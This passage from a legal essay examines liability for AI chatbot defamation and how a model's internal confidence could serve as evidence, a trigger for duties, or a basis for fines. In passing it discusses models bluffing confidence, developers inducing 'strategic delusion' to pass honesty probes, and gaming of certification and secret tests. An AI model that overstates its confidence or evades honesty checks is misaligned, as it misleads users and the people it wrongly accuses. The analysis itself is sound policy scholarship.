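The model's choice of *c* affects only the term (*c* − *q*)², which is zero when *c* equals *q*, so honest confidence gives the lowest expected penalty. The table compares this rule with one that doesn't square the gap, using a claim with a 0.7 chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty, squared gap | Expected penalty, plain gap |
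|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The plain gap looks just as fair, but it rewards the model for claiming certainty.

The Brier score also penalises strategic delusion, at least on claims that testers can check. A model that is sincerely 95% confident in a falsehood passes an honesty check but receives a penalty of about 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.

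The incentive to be honest weakens if the company also benefits when the model sounds confident. Suppose customers prefer confident answers, and a reported confidence of *c* is worth 0.2 × *c* to the company, on the same scale as the Brier penalty. The company then does best when the model overstates its confidence by 0.1. A legal threshold is worse, because reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 could excuse the company from liability while raising its expected Brier penalty by only 0.04.

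The Brier score alone would be a poor legal test of calibration. Hartline and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a squared error that never approaches zero. Someone who gives heads a 0.5 chance on every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25, however many tosses she predicts. A company whose users ask hard questions would therefore look worse than an equally well calibrated one whose users ask easy questions.

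### Tests the developer does not control

A regulator could keep some probes and test questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Sutradhar and Roger did something similar when they examined activations that their training had not directly targeted.

Keeping the measure secret is hard in litigation, because a company accused of fraud will expect to examine the method used against it. Repeated testing also reveals information about the measure. If a company submits enough versions of an unreliable model, one will probably pass by luck, so a regulator would have to limit the attempts and count the failures. Google's accident shows that a company also needs records of what each training penalty could affect, since a promise to keep a measure out of training may fail without anyone noticing. Secrecy would not protect against strategic delusion, because the probe would correctly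 classify the model as sincere.

Outside auditors could look for delusion by inspecting what the developer rewarded. Evans and colleagues suggest certifying only types of system whose honesty is easier to check, and examining how developers built them. They worry that the cost and restrictions would deter developers. A legal excuse available only to certified systems would give developers a reason to take part, but it would also give them a reason to game the certification.

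Auditors need independence as well as access. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A developer that hires the expert who certifies its model's sincerity creates much the same conflict of interest.

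### Penalties for confident error

A legislature might instead make a company pay more when its model was confident in a falsehood. This would discourage bluffing, but a court sees only the statements people sue over, so it would not reward the company for the thousands of true statements its model made with confidence.

Penalizing only false statements removes the Brier score's incentive to report confidence accurately. If the penalty at confidence *c* is *c*² for a false statement and zero for a true one, the expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*c*², where *q* is the chance that the statement is true. For a claim with a 0.7 chance of being true, the expected penalty is 0.147 at a confidence of 0.7, 0.075 at 0.5, and 0 at 0. The company therefore minimizes its expected penalty by making its model express no confidence in any claim.

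Liability would encourage companies to make their models hedge, and customers' preference for confident answers would discourage it, but the two pressures would produce honest confidence only by luck. The marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem by giving points for right answers and deducting them for wrong ones. A regulator could use the same scheme in a test, while courts continued to compensate people for actual harm. The penalty for confident errors would then apply to the model's whole record, and a company whose model hedged every answer would miss out on points for right ones.

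### How people game good faith

People also arrange to have convenient beliefs. In an 1877 essay, the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs, talks himself out of his doubts, and sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought him guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had. The shipowner is strategically deluded in much the way Evans and colleagues fear, and he too would fail the requirement of reasonable grounds.

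Organisations can do this without anyone deceiving themselves. In *Global-Tech*, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. His favourable opinion may have been sincere. Executives can also keep doubts out of email and let subordinates decide what not to pass on. People can therefore game the standard of human good faith, but courts still find it useful.

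The main difference is how much control the interested party has. Clifford's shipowner had to talk himself out of his doubts, could not check whether he had succeeded, and might have remembered them under cross-examination. A developer can retrain a model, read its activations and try again until the reading is favourable. A court can look for these attempts in the developer's records, but questioning the released model won't reveal them.

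## What legal work could confidence do without being treated as belief?

Some lawyers and AI researchers would drop the speaker's belief from the legal test, mostly because they doubt that a chatbot believes anything. Under that test, a model's internal confidence could not establish good faith, but it could still show how risky a statement was and what the developer could have done about it.

To compare the proposals, suppose that the model's internal confidence that the applicant had a conviction was either 0.95 or 0.30. In both cases the chatbot stated the conviction as fact, and the applicant can prove that he lost the flat because of that statement.

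### Judging the statement

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised this. To judge how likely a statement is to be false, evaluators would use everything they know, including facts that emerged later. To judge whether an AI system could have recognised this, they would consider only what the system could easily have found out and what its developer should have given it. They would ignore why the system made the statement.

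To decide what was feasible, evaluators could look at the output of similar systems in the same situation. Suppose an AI sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. The claim would be negligent if nearly all other sales systems would have been more truthful or expressed uncertainty. Or evaluators could train benchmark systems to score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement would be negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark systems both scored it below a set threshold.

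Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and evaluators who have checked the court records assign 0.01 to the claim that the applicant has a conviction. If the benchmark systems assign it 0.2, the chatbot's statement was negligent, whether its own confidence was 0.95 or 0.30. If they assign it 0.8, perhaps because a newspaper had wrongly reported a conviction, the statement was not negligent. This standard relies on the confidence of other systems, so a developer gains nothing by deploying a model that is confident in false claims, or a deliberately weak one.

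Evaluators could also grade a system's whole record. Evans and colleagues suggest adding up (1 − accuracy)^*a* for each statement, where a larger *a* gives more weight to serious falsehoods. If *a* is 1, ten statements with an accuracy of 0.9 together count as much as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 3, they count a hundredth as much.

The main objection is that some institution has to decide what is true, and governments or other interests might capture it. In response, Evans and colleagues would keep many rulings provisional and permit any suitably cautious statement, even that the Earth is flat, if the system adds that almost every scientist disagrees. This is sensible for science but bad for the applicant, because it would also permit a cautiously worded rumour about him. However, a dispute about a criminal record is much easier to settle than one about the minimum wage.

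### Judging the developer's conduct

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules about intention might shield people who use AI from liability, since AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the system. In copyright, for example, they would examine whether a company had made enough effort to reduce risk, rather than litigate every output.

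Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, propose something similar for defamation. They would abolish the state-of-mind requirement for AI speech but reject strict liability because it might shut down a promising industry. A developer would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false speech, and following agreed best practices would give it a safe harbour.

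This would change little for the applicant, since most states already let a private person sue for negligence. It would help Starbuck much more, because he has to prove actual malice. But actual malice is a constitutional requirement, so a legislature cannot simply remove it. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that the requirement exists because people who fear ruinous damages censor more than their false statements. Henderson and colleagues reply that this concern seems to apply less to AI, which has no state of mind. Their reply is incomplete, because a developer who fears damages could also deprive users of true information.

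Another difficulty is that an industry's standard practices may be poor. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, whose crews had missed storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand held that common practice doesn't settle what is prudent, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If developers can measure a model's confidence at little expense but none of them uses the measurement, a court could find them all careless.

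### Notice, warnings and records

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company might meet the existing standard for actual malice if it refused to act after someone told it about a particular falsehood. Companies would then need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely similar to how websites handle copyright complaints. This approach has the considerable advantage that nobody would have to read a model's activations.

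However, the applicant cannot complain about an accusation he hasn't heard of. Henderson and colleagues add that a chatbot usually writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to take down. They also say that people could use false complaints to suppress true information about themselves.

Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, deal more directly with a victim's lack of information. They regard hallucinations as inevitable and sometimes even desirable, and would give developers breathing space for them if they warned users how common hallucinations are and kept search records for a limited time to help victims prove harm to their reputations. Those developers would count as distributors, like bookshops, which are generally liable only if they knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory. Users who carelessly spread a hallucination would be treated like an incompetent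 journalist who relied on a bad source.

The argument for such leniency is that an AI answer can be a useful starting point for research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. It is weaker when users don't do the rest of the research, and the landlord did none. The comparison with a bookshop is also strained, because a bookshop doesn't write the books it sells.

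It is also unclear whether a warning should excuse much. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that someone who prints an accusation alongside the response to it also signals that the accusation may be wrong, but can still be liable for repeating it. Henderson and colleagues found OpenAI warning users about errors on its website while advertising "Instant Answers" in an app store. The records seem to be the better part of the proposal. They could show the applicant which landlords had asked about him, though they would also create a store of sensitive searches.

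### Treating the chatbot as a product

Nina Brown would approach AI defamation through product liability, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Under the main American test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The Volokh Conspiracy gives one example of such an alternative, code that checks quotations and blocks invented ones. A developer could do the same for claims about criminal convictions.

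Courts can weigh a precaution with a formula that Judge Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is its cost, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that an AI system's own predictions could supply *P*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a false accusation costs its victim £2,000 on average, an automatic search of court records costs 5p, a human review costs £150, and either check would catch the error. If the model is calibrated, a claim with 0.30 confidence has a 70% chance of being false, so the expected loss is £1,400 and both checks are worth their cost. At 0.95, the expected loss is £100, so the search is still worthwhile but the human review is not.

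A confidence score of 0.95 protects the developer less if it is badly calibrated. If the model is right about private people only 54% of the time, the expected loss is £920, and the human review is worth paying for.

The usual objection is that a chatbot's answer is speech. Bambauer observes in *Negligent AI Speech* that people have always given bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale. Courts have not held publishers liable for much of it. Henderson and colleagues cite a case in which the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not held liable for describing a deadly mushroom as edible. Aeronautical charts are the exception, presumably because a pilot uses a chart as an instrument. A landlord screening tenants arguably uses a chatbot in much the same way.

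In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) reports that American courts have begun to allow claims about the design of chatbots and social media. But the cases he describes mostly concern features such as missing age checks, which a court can criticise without deciding whether a particular sentence was false.

### What liability would do to the models

Henderson and colleagues think some liability rules would lead developers to design worse models. If developers were liable whenever a model defamed someone, they might build models that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. The applicant would be safer, but a landlord who asked about a fraudster might be told he was an ideal tenant. Henderson and colleagues cite a California case in which school districts gave glowing references to an administrator who went on to sexually assault a student at his next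 school. The court allowed the student to sue the districts for misrepresentation.

A different drawback of a rule about knowledge is that it might discourage a developer from correcting its model's false statements by hand, because doing so creates evidence that the developer knew about them. Henderson and colleagues argue that a good-faith effort to remove falsehoods should not increase a developer's liability.

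Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for other people's content. This creates a further distortion, because a model that only quotes websites is more likely to qualify for protection than one that writes its own answers, even though quotations can mislead badly. One model that only quoted websites, asked what to do during a seizure, replied with the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This".

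Henderson and colleagues would prefer models that detect their own uncertainty and decline to answer when it is high. In 2023 they called this an unsolved problem that required changes to both training and how a model answers. They also warned against relying on a model's stated confidence alone. In one experiment they cite, answers a model gave with "100%" certainty were less accurate than those at any other level except 0%. Later training methods have made calibrated confidence more practical, at least on the kinds of question used in training, which strengthens the case for expecting developers to use it.

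### Inferring fault from the design

Several recent proposals keep the idea of a guilty mind but look for it in the people who built the system. Mukherjee and Chang would examine an AI system's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a measure of care. Rewarding a system for imitating a competitor's branding would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence.

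Mukherjee and Chang treat a model's logged confidence scores and warnings as evidence of what a reasonable developer with the same tool would have foreseen, so nobody at the company needs to have read the scores. They compare the developer to a drug company that cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own data predicted it. This evidence can support a negligence claim, but it doesn't prove that anyone had the doubts that actual malice requires.

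However, they go too far in suggesting that developers cannot claim ignorance of any risk reflected in the training data. That data includes much of the internet, so this would cover almost every risk.

Hilbert traces responsibility through five layers of human decisions: what the system optimises, how its developer trains it, how a company deploys it, what the user asks, and how people respond when it fails. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer set the odds without choosing the result of any particular throw, so it can be liable for a foreseeable category of harm even though nobody intended the specific output. In the applicant's case, the developer might have rewarded the model for guessing, and a property website might have offered it to landlords without connecting it to court records. A court would divide the responsibility between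 the developer and the website.

The weakness of this account is that every failure can be traced to somebody's decision, even when the developer was very careful. To separate careful developers from careless ones, a court would still have to examine what they could have foreseen and prevented, which is the ordinary negligence test. Hilbert's more important suggestion may be a rebuttable presumption of defect. Under it, a company whose system caused a foreseeable kind of harm would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Walters lost on negligence largely because he had to supply the evidence on these points himself.

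Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts use a list of factors to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would score systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and average the results. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that systems might game it. It also measures the wrong thing for this case, because a chatbot that answers one question plans very little and would presumably score low, even though the applicant lost his flat because of a single sentence.

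The table shows who would probably be liable to him under each approach.

| Approach | Internal confidence of 0.95 | Internal confidence of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent falsehood (Evans and colleagues) | The developer, if comparable systems would have doubted the claim | The same; the low figure helps to show that doubt was feasible |
| Standard practices (Henderson and colleagues) | Nobody, if the developer followed them | The developer, if it was standard to decline at low confidence |
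| Notice (Volokh) | Nobody, because nobody had complained | Nobody, for the same reason |
| Warnings and records (Lidsky and Daves) | Nobody, if the developer met both duties | Possibly the developer, if a logged doubt gives a distributor reason to know |
| Product liability (Brown) | The developer, if a cheap search would have prevented the error | The developer, more clearly, since it could also have blocked the claim |
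| Design as evidence of fault (Mukherjee and Chang) | The developer, if its tests had shown such figures to be unreliable | The developer, because its own system predicted the error |
| Presumption of defect (Hilbert) | The developer, unless it proves adequate care | The same, but care would be harder to prove |

The landlord is not liable for defamation in any row, because she only read the accusation. She could be liable if she passed it on to another landlord. Henderson and colleagues point out that an effective warning would make her position worse, since she would have known the claim might be wrong.

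### A reason to check

Confidence could also have a narrower role inside any of these schemes, as the trigger for a duty. Suppose a statute required a chatbot to find a source before accusing a named person of a crime whenever its confidence was below 0.9. If its confidence was 0.30 and it skipped the search, the developer would be liable for that omission, and nobody would need to ask what the model believed.

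At a confidence of 0.95, the duty would not apply. The developer would have obeyed the statute and the applicant would probably lose, even though a 5p search might have exposed the mistake. It makes more sense to require a source for every such accusation and use confidence to decide how good the source must be. A chatbot at 0.95 might rely on a single newspaper report, while one at 0.30 would need a court record that matched the man's date of birth. Developers would also gain less by inflating the model's confidence. The model could still report a real conviction, unlike one that only flatters people.

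A duty to hedge would protect the applicant less, since the landlord could still turn him down over a conviction he "may" have. Hedging suits an uncertain delivery date better than an accusation of fraud. Henderson and colleagues suggest limiting what AI says on particularly sensitive subjects, and unsourced accusations of crime seem an obvious place to start.

### Evidence after the event

A developer could use confidence to show that it had been careful, but it would need records covering many claims. In the 0.95 case, it might prove that its system's claims about private people at that confidence level were right about 95% of the time, and that it blocked accusations with lower confidence. That would be decent evidence of care, although a court could still ask why it had not searched for a source. In the 0.30 case, the same records would count heavily against the developer, because its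 system had released an accusation with a 70% chance of being false. If a competitor blocked such claims, the applicant would also have evidence of a practical precaution, which Walters lacked.

Courts would have to be careful not to treat a developer's whole record of doubtful answers as proof of fault. Any developer that measures confidence will collect such answers, so that inference would penalize it for measuring. The fault in the 0.30 case is that the system produced the accusation despite a warning about that specific accusation.

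A low confidence figure in the log is also a warning, even if nobody saw it at the time. The applicant could use a figure of 0.30 to show that the error was foreseeable, which is enough for negligence. A figure of 0.95 gives no such warning, so the applicant would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests in which the model was overconfident about private people. A legislature could add confidence figures to the records that Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep, so that both sides would have them.

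### Damages

The applicant lost the flat whether the model's confidence was 0.95 or 0.30, so his compensation should not depend on that number. He would have a good case for compensation if he could prove the connection between the model's output and his loss. In comments published by The Volokh Conspiracy, the tort scholar Goldberg thought a private person would seem to have a strong claim if an AI hallucination about them led to the loss of a job, and losing a flat is similar.

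Confidence is more relevant to punishment. Under *Gertz*, the applicant would have to prove knowledge or recklessness to win punitive damages, and an unread figure of 0.30 would not prove either. Emails showing that managers knew their chatbot routinely stated such low-confidence claims as fact, and chose not to change this, would be much stronger evidence. A regulator could instead base a fine on the difference between stated and internal confidence. If a flat assertion counts as a stated confidence of 1, the difference is 0.70 when internal confidence is 0.30 and 0.05 when it is 0.95. Such a fine would target bluffing directly, but a developer could also reduce it by making the model more confident in its mistakes.

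In the 0.95 case there may be nobody at fault, and the applicant would then bear the loss under every rule that requires fault. Hilbert mentions the American fund for vaccine injuries as a possible template. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements that leave open whether the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on chatbots could compensate people like the applicant, whatever the model's confidence had been.

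Easier compensation would attract weak claims as well as good ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* raises this problem about AI libel suits in general. The fund would at least have to confirm that the applicant had a clean record and that the chatbot had told a landlord otherwise. Without search records, it might have only the landlord's word for what the chatbot said.
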